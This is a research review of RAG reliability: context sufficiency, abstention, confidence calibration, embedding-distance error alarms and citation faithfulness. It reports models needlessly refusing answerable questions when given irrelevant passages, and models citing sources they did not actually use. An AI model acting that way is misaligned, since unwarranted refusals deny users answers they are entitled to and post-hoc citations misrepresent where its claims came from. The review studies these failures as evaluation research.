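Joren and colleagues wanted to label large datasets, so they first tested automatic raters on 115 question-text pairs that people had labelled by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with the human label on all but eight pairs (93 percent). Checking whether the text contained the known right answer matched the human label in 80.9 percent of cases, but a system in use does not have that answer.

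The hand-labelled pairs also show most clearly how models behave, because the labels do not depend on a rater. The text was sufficient to answer 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Text | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
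| GPT-4o | insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

With sufficient text, the three models got similar shares of answers right. They differed in how many of their errors were on insufficient text. Claude made 19 of its 21 errors there, so a perfect sufficiency check would have prevented those 19 but also lost five right answers. GPT-4o made half of its 16 errors there, so the same check would have prevented eight errors and lost 12 right answers. The numbers are small and the models old, but they show that the value of a signal about the text depends on which model reads the text.

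The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the text was sufficient to answer each question in three larger sets: 452 time-sensitive questions from FreshQA, and 500 questions each from Musique and HotpotQA, many of which require combining several facts. When the text was insufficient, the strongest models still answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly. On Musique, for instance, GPT-4o answered 61.4 percent correctly with insufficient text and 83.4 percent with sufficient text.

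Some of these right answers were lucky. A guess has a 50 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question or a question about which of two bands has more members. In other cases the text supplied one part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. For example, one question was which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played in the television comedy "Married... with Children". The text listed the actresses in the film but not their television roles, so the role had to come from the model's memory. Models also guessed the intended meaning of ambiguous questions, and sometimes the rater was mistaken.

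Joren and colleagues think that most of the right answers came from what the models already knew, although some remained after they removed questions that the model could answer without documents. On their deliberately hard, hand-labelled set, the models were right on only 8 to 23 percent of questions with insufficient text. So the figure of 35 to 62 percent depends partly on the questions, and it would probably be lower for a company's private documents.

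Even with sufficient text, the three strongest models answered only 67 to 72 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly. For some errors, the source and the answer key disagreed. For others, the text contained all the facts, but the model failed to combine them or made an arithmetic mistake. The researchers could not find the cause of a substantial number of errors.

### Did documents make the models less cautious?

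The study's most quoted result is that models declined to answer less often once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 percent, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident.

A fall in abstention is not necessarily a fault, however, because good documents make more questions answerable. Gemini's figure of 100 percent comes from FreshQA, where the answers change over time and a model without documents has good reason to decline. The text was sufficient for 77.4 percent of these questions. A model that declined exactly when the text was insufficient would have had an abstention rate of 22.6 percent, not far above Gemini's 18.6. (Claude's 52 percent is hard to reconcile with the study's own accuracy results,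 which imply that Claude with documents was right on about half of the questions or more in every dataset.)

Error rates are better evidence of lost caution. Chen and colleagues cite the same study's finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2 percent without documents to 66.1 percent with insufficient text. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the results without documents cover all the questions, while those for insufficient text cover only the questions for which the search had failed, and these may be harder in general.

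### A rule that uses sufficiency and confidence

The simplest way to use a sufficiency check is to decline whenever the text is insufficient. On the larger datasets, this would have thrown away all the right answers that the models gave without sufficient text. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check with the model's estimate of its own answer. They trained a logistic regression, which amounts to the following formula:

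$$p(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 c+\beta_2 s)}}$$

Here *c* is the model's self-rated probability of being right, and *s* is 1 if the rater labels the text sufficient and 0 otherwise. The training data determine the three weights. The system declines to answer if *p* is below a threshold, which the developer can raise for risky questions, such as medical ones, and lower for less risky ones.

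For commercial models, the researchers obtained *c* by prompting the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether an answer was correct. To save computation, they took *s* from FLAMe, a smaller rater with an accuracy of 87.8 percent on the hand-labelled pairs. They split the text into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted it as sufficient if FLAMe rated any single chunk sufficient. This could miss cases where the necessary facts are in different chunks, which may matter for questions that take several steps.

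The rule raised the accuracy of the answers given by about 2 to 10 percent compared with self-rated confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10 percent for the open model Gemma 2 27B when it answered only the highest-scoring questions, and more than 5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro at an answer rate near 70 percent. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4 percent of the time, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero and the rule gave no gain. The gains elsewhere mean that the models' self-ratings did not fully reflect whether the text contained an answer. They support using sufficiency alongside the self-ratings, but not in place of them.

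Training a model to be more cautious worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of them. In one version, all 400 were cases with insufficient text. On Musique, the original model declined 11.8 percent of questions and got 59.4 percent wrong, while the trained model declined 2.2 percent and got 74.8 percent wrong. Training on the same examples with no "I don't know" answers reduced abstention to zero, so the other 1,600 examples seem to have mainly taught the model to answer.

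In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, two members of the team, Rashtchian and Juan (2026), describe a Google system that divides up a complex question and keeps searching while it lacks sufficient context to answer.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

Telling a model to abstain works far better when evidence is missing than when it is false. Setiawan gave three open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the same questions with different sets of passages and told them to abstain if the text did not contain enough information. When all five passages were high-ranking search results without the answer, the models answered at most 1 percent of the questions. When one of the five had been altered to include a falsehood, they answered 41.6 percent on average, ranging from 13.6 to 74.3 percent across models and datasets. About 63 percent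 of these answers repeated the falsehood, and only 3 percent were right.

The models had arguably followed their instructions, because an altered passage does contain enough information for an answer. To detect the error, a system needs a second source or the model's own memory. Setiawan tested memory by having each model also answer without documents, and abstain if it confidently gave an answer that differed from its first. The models answered only 13.3 percent of the questions that came with a false passage. But with five good passages, their answer rate fell from 79.3 to 33.4 percent, and they declined about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Their memory was unreliable, since without documents they got only 12 percent of the questions in the false-passage test right. A model that knew more might do better, but Setiawan did not test larger models.

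Chen and colleagues found that models were much less cautious when evidence was missing. They gave 12 open models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, a similar instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0 to 99.3 percent of the questions that had insufficient evidence. Size does not explain the difference from Setiawan's result, because several of the 12 models are at least as large as Setiawan's.

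The most likely explanation is that the studies differed in how close the evidence came to being sufficient. Setiawan removed every passage known to contain the answer. Chen and colleagues often removed or replaced only one of several necessary passages, or kept a passage and asked a different question about it. In one of their examples, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, and the passages name Bong Joon-ho but don't give his birth year. A model may recognise that a text is far from answering a question but fail to notice that a single fact is missing. Setiawan also required the models to fill in a separate field with "answer" or "abstain", which may have encouraged them to abstain.

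In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Phi-4 answered the fewest insufficient cases but also declined 18.3 percent of the sufficient ones. The smallest model declined almost none in either condition.

### What extra passages do to stated confidence

Whether retrieved text raises a model's confidence for good reasons is a separate question from how it affects the model's answers. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024), an early study of medical exam questions, found large differences between models. It measured the probability that each model gave to its preferred option. When Phi-3.5 was wrong, this probability averaged .51 without documents and .80 or more with three unrelated ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed between .27 and .28 whatever the documents were, barely above the .25 of a random choice among four options.

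Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, ran a more controlled test of stated confidence. They took a passage that supports the right answer and added two others, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both added passages were of the same type, which was either irrelevant (about something else), relevant (on the topic but without the answer) or contradicting (supporting a wrong answer). The researchers asked small open models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The table gives averages over four datasets and the three possible positions of the correct passage.

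| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | .093 | .684 | .108 | .653 |
| Plus two irrelevant | .163 | .549 | .121 | .606 |
| Plus two relevant | .142 | .580 | .131 | .598 |
| Plus two contradicting | .492 | .504 | .491 | .494 |

With contradicting passages, stated confidence and accuracy were on average 49 points apart, and confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On the two datasets for which Liu and colleagues plotted average confidence, it was about as high as when the models saw only the correct passage. The models chose one of the competing answers and rated it as if there had been no conflict. Llama did somewhat better when the correct passage came last (ECE of .445) than when it came first (.525), but its calibration was still very poor.

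Irrelevant passages raised the average stated confidence and made it less accurate, even though they contain no information about the question. Llama's AUROC fell more with irrelevant passages than with relevant ones. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that additional text creates false certainty by itself, and the results support them, at least for these small models.

They also tested Llama without a correct passage. With only irrelevant passages, its ECE was .273, worse than in any condition with a correct passage except the one that also included contradicting text. But its AUROC was .738, higher than with the correct passage alone. This is probably because the correct passage makes most answers right, leaving fewer wrong answers for confidence to distinguish from right ones. Without it, whether an answer is right depends on what the model remembers, and stated confidence partly follows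 that. With only contradicting passages, the AUROC was .416, so answers with higher confidence were more often wrong.

The models' confidence was also unreliable with ordinary searches. With the top three results from Wikipedia, average ECE ranged from .41 to .58 across four models and two retrievers, and average AUROC from .55 to .68. These AUROCs are below the range Yona and colleagues gave for factual questions, so the models' own confidence is a weak alternative to retrieval scores in these systems.

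Liu and colleagues made the models' confidence more reliable through training. Their method, also called NOVA, trains a model to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on its own memory when the passages conflict or none of them helps. They had each model write many responses to questions from HotpotQA and kept about 2,000 in which the model judged the passages correctly and gave a well-matched confidence. On prompts like those in the test above, ECE fell by an average of 10.9 points across the four models. For Llama, it fell from .411 to .266, and AUROC rose from .605 to .751. But Llama's accuracy fell by about five points, while the other three models gained between one and two.

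### When none of the passages helps

Zhou and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which a model declines a question it could have answered from memory. They asked each question repeatedly without documents to test whether the model could answer it, then asked it again with ten passages. For Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model, they counted right answers and justified refusals as good responses.

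Without documents, the model declined 2.7 percent of all questions and none of those it could answer on its own. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 36.3 percent of all questions and 35.5 percent of those it could answer on its own, and the share of good responses fell from 42.7 to 29.0 percent. When one of the ten passages was helpful, the model never declined and gave good responses to 86.3 percent of questions.

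Newer models also decline to answer more often when given retrieved text. In tests for *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, Qwen3.6's abstention rate rose from 22.6 percent without documents to 74.9 percent with five retrieved abstracts, and Qwen3.8's rose from 4.0 to 49.8 percent. Both models were less accurate with the abstracts than without them. When the search had missed the relevant paper, they declined because the abstracts lacked the figure, instead of trying to answer from memory.

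These results appear to contradict Joren and colleagues, who found that documents made models decline less, but documents do not change abstention in the same direction for every model. Part of the difference comes from the models' starting points. Without documents, Gemini declined every question on FreshQA, so its abstention rate could only fall, while Qwen 2.5 declined almost none and had little room to fall. The documents also differed, because Joren and colleagues used the mix of sufficient and insufficient text that their datasets and searches supplied, whereas Zhou and colleagues used ten passages that all lacked the answer.

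One possible remedy is to train the model when to refuse. Zhou and colleagues compared three training methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. R-tuning uses no passages and trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. The second method puts irrelevant passages in the training prompts and asks for a refusal only if the model does not know the answer. The third mixes helpful and irrelevant passages and always asks for the right answer. The first three columns of results come from the test with ten irrelevant passages.

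| Training | Declined, though the model knew | Good responses | Brier score | Good responses with one helpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | .325 | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | .408 | 83.0% |
| Irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | .216 | 78.7% |
| Mixed passages | 0% | 43.0% | .189 | 82.0% |

R-tuning nearly doubled the number of unnecessary refusals, but it still raised the share of good responses because the model correctly declined many questions whose answers it did not know. Training with irrelevant passages gave the best result when the search failed. But when one passage was helpful, the model trained this way declined 23 percent of the questions, and the untrained model gave more good responses than any trained model.

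Chen and colleagues offer a reason for this pattern. Such training teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer from memory, but retrieval is meant to supply information the model doesn't remember. The model may therefore decline even when the answer is in the prompt.

The model trained on mixed passages had the best Brier score in the failed searches, .189, although it never declined a question. So a model can have relatively good confidence estimates without using them to abstain. A developer could still set a threshold outside the model and withhold answers whose confidence falls below it. Zhou and colleagues had some success with thresholds when they also compared the model's uncertainty with and without the documents.

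### Overconfident or underconfident?

Liu and colleagues describe models that become overconfident when other passages accompany a correct one. Zhou and colleagues found that models given one helpful passage among ten were mostly underconfident, except on questions whose answers they did not know at all. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

The most important difference is probably how confidence was measured. Liu and colleagues used the confidence that the model states, which tends to be high. Zhou and colleagues used agreement among 16 sampled answers for their analysis of over- and underconfidence. If 13 of the 16 agree, the confidence is 81 percent. If the majority answer is right 95 percent of the time in such cases, the model counts as underconfident, even though it might have stated a confidence of 95 percent or more.

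Zhou and colleagues also measured stated confidence, and their results show how much the choice of measure matters. On the English test set, with one helpful passage among ten, the Brier score was .026 when confidence was measured by agreement and .208 when the model stated a number with its answer. The model, questions and passages were the same in both cases.

The studies also used different passages and questions. Zhou and colleagues added search results that lacked the answer, and their questions needed only one fact. Liu and colleagues found the most severe overconfidence when passages supported a wrong answer, and some of their questions required several facts. Zhou and colleagues also excluded refusals when they calculated confidence, which may have removed some of the least certain cases.

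The two studies agree more closely about searches that find nothing useful. When Llama was given only irrelevant passages, Liu and colleagues measured a large gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found strong overconfidence in this situation even when they used agreement to measure confidence. In their tests, irrelevant passages lowered the model's accuracy even on questions that it reliably answered correctly without documents.

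## Can the distance between an answer and its sources reveal an error?

A system can use answer-source similarity as an alarm for errors, on the assumption that an invented answer will resemble none of the passages in the prompt. It finds the passage closest to the answer and flags the answer as a likely error if even that passage is far away. With **a** for the embedding of the answer and **p** for the embedding of a passage, the distance is:

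$$\text{distance}=1-\max_{\mathbf{p}}\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{p})$$

If the answer has cosines of .62, .71 and .88 with three passages, its distance is 1 minus the highest cosine, or .12. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a finer version for long answers, which compares every sentence of the answer with every sentence of the sources. The answer sentence least similar to its closest source sentence is the most likely error.

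The alarm works only if false answers usually lie farther from the sources than true ones.

### What one changed fact does to an embedding

Suppose a passage gives 1791 as the year *The Magic Flute* premiered in Vienna, and the model answers that the opera premiered in Vienna in 1790. The opera, event and city match the passage, so the answer's distance from it would probably be about the same as with the right year.

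Adding "not" can have just as little effect. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) took a sentence from US federal regulations, which said that more funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of .96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave .98, so the sentence with the opposite meaning was closer.

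*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared how an encoder scores false and faithful versions of 8,327 texts, including encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and short stories. A language model wrote two versions of each text. One was a near-copy with a single altered fact, such as a beryllium surface in place of a magnesium one. The other kept all the facts but changed the wording. The near-copies had an average cosine similarity of .992 with the originals, and the rewrites averaged .827. The encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.6 percent of cases, so any threshold loose enough to accept most of the rewrites would also accept nearly all the near-copies, despite their errors.

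Adeola tested only one small encoder, and nobody checked the generated texts by hand. The rewrites were also about five times as long as the originals, which partly explains their lower cosine. But the .992 figure for the false copies does not depend on the rewrites.

Other tests had similar results. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20 and 5 percent. The right answer was closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *RFCLLM* (2026), a test of language models on network protocols, a cosine threshold of 0.6 accepted "Disconnected" as a match for "Connected" and rejected a correct answer that was longer and more detailed than the reference answer.

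These failures are to be expected from contrastive training, which mostly teaches an encoder to tell subjects apart. Adeola tried to correct this by training the encoder to rank each faithful rewrite above the false copy. The share of cases in the right order rose from 0.4 to 29 percent, but when the encoder compared summaries with their articles, the correlation between its cosines and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from .21 to .02. A summary leaves out many facts, and the new training had taught the encoder to treat a missing fact as a difference. Most answers in a RAG system leave out even more of their source than a summary does. Such training can also make an encoder worse at searching, as the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) states.

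### A threshold that catches 95 percent of errors

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, December 2025) tests whether the distance between an answer and its sources can still be used to flag errors in practice. It measures faithfulness, or whether the source supports the answer. It sets the threshold for flagging an answer by conformal calibration, a statistical method that lets a developer choose in advance what share of errors to catch.

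The developer first collects *n* answers that are known to be wrong, computes the distance of each, and sorts the distances from lowest to highest. If the alarm may miss a share α of errors, the threshold is

$$\hat{\tau}=s_{(\lceil (n+1)\alpha\rceil)}$$

where *s*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th lowest distance and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The system then flags every new answer whose distance is at or above the threshold. With 599 known errors and α at .05, for example, the threshold is the 30th lowest distance. If a new error is of the same kind as the known ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 600 places in the ranking. Its chance of falling below the threshold is therefore 30 in 600, or 5 percent.

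This guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because the calculation uses no right answers. A random number would also catch 95 percent of errors, but only by flagging 95 percent of all answers. A score's usefulness therefore depends on its false alarm rate, the share of faithful answers that the system flags.

Sinha's main score is the average of three measures: the distance to the closest passage, an entailment model's estimate of whether one text follows from another, and the share of the answer's words that have no close match in the source. With a target of 95 percent, the combined score gave the following results.

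| Test set | Origin of the errors | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | ordinary output of six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they belong to a different question. On HaluEval, the alarm flagged every faithful answer and missed about one in 20 errors. Sinha tested distance alone only on HaluEval, where it also flagged every faithful answer, with both an ordinary encoder and a large one from OpenAI.

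GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, did far better on HaluEval. Sinha gave it each answer with its source and asked whether the answer was faithful to the source. It caught 67 percent of the errors with 7 percent false alarms, and checking 200 answers cost about two cents.

### Is the comparison fair?

The target of catching 95 percent of errors makes the false alarm rates look worse than they are. A random alarm that met this target would also flag 95 percent of correct answers, so the 100 percent on HaluEval is only slightly worse than chance. The language model judge had no such target and missed a third of the errors, so the false alarm rates of 100 and 7 percent were measured at different detection rates.

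However, the combined score still performs poorly when the target is relaxed. When it caught 81 percent of HaluEval's errors, it also flagged 90 percent of the faithful answers. Sinha estimates that it would flag about 78 percent of faithful answers if it caught 67 percent of errors, as the judge did. If a system gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong, each method would catch 67 errors at these rates, but the judge would also flag 63 good answers and the combined score about 700.

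Sinha doesn't give an AUROC, but one can be estimated from the scores on HaluEval, which averaged .332 for wrong answers and .302 for faithful ones, with standard deviations of .14 and .12. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be about .56, slightly above chance. Yet the alarm did worse than chance at every setting tested. This is possible because the wrong answers' scores were more spread out, so many of them were probably among the very lowest as well as the very highest. An alarm that flagged only the most distant answers might therefore be of some use, but Sinha did not test one.

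The other two sets with high false alarm rates contain few faithful answers. The RAGTruth rate comes from only 65 faithful answers, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 77 to 94.5 percent, so the alarm may have been no better than chance. In WikiBio, 92 percent of the 238 biographies contained errors, which leaves about 19 without any, too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

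### How HaluEval's errors were made

HaluEval's errors and the swapped answers are both artificial, though Sinha calls the first real and the second synthetic. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and the relevant source text, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. They did this in two ways for each question, then had ChatGPT choose the more plausible result. In the example in their instructions, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70".

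One of Sinha's two largest test sets uses swapped answers, which are unusually easy to detect, and the other uses errors that Li and colleagues selected to be hard to recognise. Neither set therefore shows how many errors a working RAG system could catch in its own answers by measuring their distance from the sources. RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors arose in ordinary use of the models, but the sample is small.

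How the errors were produced also weakens Sinha's claim that distance becomes less useful as models improve. Sinha bases this claim on GPT-3's errors in WikiBio, which strayed from the source, and those of ChatGPT, a later model with more training on human feedback, which stayed close to it. But only ChatGPT had been told to write plausible errors. On RAGTruth, where no model was given such an instruction, the false alarm rates were similar for OpenAI's models (89 percent), Llama 2 (86 percent) and Mistral (88 percent).

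### Later tests

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) later found that embeddings can separate right from wrong answers in HaluEval. Marín divided the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source. A low ratio means that the answer stays near the question and contains little from the source. On 10,000 HaluEval questions, this ratio had an average AUROC of .805 across five encoders. So Sinha's conclusion that embeddings "simply cannot access" the relevant signal is too broad, at least for this dataset.

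But the signal may have little to do with faithfulness. In the same test, the cosine between the question and the answer reached .941 without using the source. That measure cannot check whether the source supports the answer, so it must be detecting something else about how the wrong answers are written. Marín points out that text written on instruction to be false carries traces of that instruction. Length may be one such trace, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, in HaluEval as well as in ordinary model output. HaluEval is therefore a poor guide to whether distance fails or the ratio works.

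Marín also argues that this kind of geometry cannot detect some errors. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally suitable kinds of answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", and their positions relative to the question don't show which is true. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the cosine between question and answer had an AUROC of .365, so the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones.

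Kersting and colleagues tested whether distance reveals artificial and ordinary errors. They measured the cosine distance from pairs of sentences to the nearest pair in the federal regulations. For the artificial errors, they had a language model change the meaning of a sentence, and distance separated the altered pairs from harmless rewordings with an AUROC of .919. For the ordinary errors, they had a small model answer questions about the regulations from memory, and people judged whether the text supported its answers. On 132 clear cases, the AUROC fell to .685, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .588 to .781.

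An AUROC of .685 is well above chance and not far below the usual range for model confidence on factual questions. However, the model in this test had no documents, so its wrong answers could be very different from the text of the regulations. In a RAG system, the model usually takes its wording from the passages even when it gets a fact wrong, so distance might be worse at revealing errors.

A larger language model that read the relevant text was again a much better judge. It gave a definite verdict on 84 percent of the 132 cases, and in these it caught every error and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the supported answers. Sinha did not test a judge on RAGTruth, but judges also do fairly well there. In *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported answers, GPT-5.4-mini reached AUROCs from .820 to .888 on RAGTruth's three kinds of task without special training. A small open model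 trained as a judge reached .918 to .935.

### Resemblance and truth

The distance between an answer and its sources mostly measures how similar they are in subject and wording. Adeola's test on summaries fits this. Before the extra training, the cosine between a summary and its article had a correlation of .41 with experts' ratings of relevance, about twice its correlation with their ratings of factual consistency. A large distance can show that an answer is off the subject, but an answer with a wrong date, a reversed claim or a false number can still be close to its sources.

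Distance also doesn't measure whether the sources are true. If a model repeats the falsehood in Setiawan's altered passage and names Anne Archer as the singer, its answer would be close to that passage and would probably pass the check. A language model judge that compares the answer only with the retrieved text would pass it too, because the answer is faithful to that text.

A check based on distance can also flag correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that a model may answer correctly from memory when the retrieved text is insufficient. Such an answer may resemble none of the passages. At best, a large distance shows that the model did not take its answer from the passages. Whether the answer is right then depends on what the model remembers, which the distance does not measure.

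## Does a citation for every claim show that an answer is right?

A citation attaches a source to one claim, so it is more specific than the distance between a whole answer and the retrieved passages. A program can compute citation coverage, the share of claims that have a citation, without reading any of the sources.

A developer can easily get full coverage by asking for it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told four models to end every sentence with exactly one citation and discarded the answers that broke the rule. All the remaining answers had full coverage, so coverage cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones under an instruction like this.

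### Five properties of a cited claim

Citation coverage measures only whether each claim has a citation. It doesn't measure whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the model used it to write the claim, or whether the claim is true. A reader who sees a citation may assume all four.

Suppose a traveller asks whether the ferry to Norra, an invented island, takes cars in January. The system replies with four sentences, each with a citation.

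| Claim | Cited source | Source exists | Source supports claim | Model used source | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry holds 40 cars. | The ferry company's page | yes | yes | no | yes |
| It sails all year. | The summer timetable | yes | no | no | yes |
| A new car ramp opened in 2019. | A newspaper link | no | no | no | yes |
| So you can take a car in January. | A travel guide from 2015 | yes | yes | yes | no |

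The model took the number of cars the ferry holds from its training data and then attached a page that gives the same number. The claim that the ferry sails all year also came from training data, but the cited timetable covers only the summer. The newspaper link never led to a page. The conclusion comes directly from the travel guide, which was right in 2015, but the ferry company has since stopped taking cars in winter.

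All four claims have citations, so citation coverage is four out of four. The stricter count, which includes only citations that support their claims, is two out of four. The two claims that fail it are true, and the false conclusion, the only sentence the traveller needed, passes. A false source can still support a claim, just as it can still provide sufficient context.

### Citations added after the fact

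Whether the model used its source is the hardest of the five properties to check, because the answer itself doesn't show it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how often models cite a source for an answer they did not take from it, which they call post-rationalization. In their example, a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document states this, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that already knows the answer may cite the first document because it agrees, or the second because it contains the word "Berlin". If it cites the first, its output is identical to that of a model that used the document.

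They call a citation of document *a* for statement *s* faithful if the system retrieved *a*, and *a* both supports *s* and had a causal effect on it. No single test can establish the causal condition, so they tested one of its consequences. If the model relied on a document, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation.

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

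The model did so in 12 percent of cases when the altered document was a random one, 55 percent when it had already cited the document for something else, and 57 percent when it had rated the document relevant but had not cited it. The abstract's claim that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness is too strong, because the figure comes from prompts that the researchers had altered to elicit such citations. Nobody has measured the share of citations in ordinary use that a model adds after the fact.

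### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

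They also added a control. A model might cite the altered passage even without the added phrase, and an experiment should not count such cases as an effect of the phrase. The attributable rate subtracts them:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{phrase added})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{no phrase})$$

In the main version of the test, the researchers insert the phrase into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing the phrase restores the original prompt, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the control rate must be zero. With random passages, the researchers had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2 percent.

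The control matters most when the model has already cited the altered passage for another sentence. If any citation of that passage in the new answer counts, the rate is 79 to 90 percent with the phrase and 100 percent without it. The rate without the phrase is 100 percent because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the attributable rate was between 11 and 20 percent.

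In the main version, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0 percent of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, all of which use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one in seven. Pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123 claims, or 12.9 percent, which is closer to one in eight. The rate was only 2.9 percent on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters.

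### Why the two rates differ

The control does not explain the gap between 57 percent and one in seven, because it subtracts nothing in the version of the test that produced both figures. The gap was only one percentage point with random passages on Natural Questions (12 percent for Command R+ and 11 percent for Qwen), so the models differed mainly when the phrase went into a passage on the topic.

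The choice of passage is probably one reason. Wallat and colleagues altered passages that Command R+ had predicted to be relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan altered any retrieved passage not cited for the claim. A phrase added to a clearly relevant passage is more likely to look like evidence.

The scoring also differed. Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, 63 to 70 percent of the total. Dividing by all cases would have lowered their 57 percent to between 36 and 40 percent. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case, because the phrase reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when they had added nothing.

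Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document alongside the original. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. Command R+ also writes an answer without citations before writing a version with them, which may make it easier to attach a source that only matches the wording. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

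Both rates depend on how one interprets a moved citation. The altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it may be following an instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory and attaches the best matching passage will pass if it chooses the same passage both times.

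### Does training for right answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained them from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards final answers that match a known right answer. If post-rationalization came from general carelessness with evidence, this training might have reduced it.

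Across the four datasets, the agents' attributable rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The agents probably improved so little because the reward never depends on the citation. An agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage gets the same reward as one that cites the right passage. R-Search also receives rewards for steps in its search, but these don't depend on citations either.

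The study only had enough data to detect changes of about seven points or more, so it can't rule out smaller improvements. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, without the searches they were trained to make. Still, the result is useful because it shows how a model can become better at finding answers without its citations becoming better evidence of where the answers came from. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows an added phrase, but have not tried it.

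### Do the cited sources exist?

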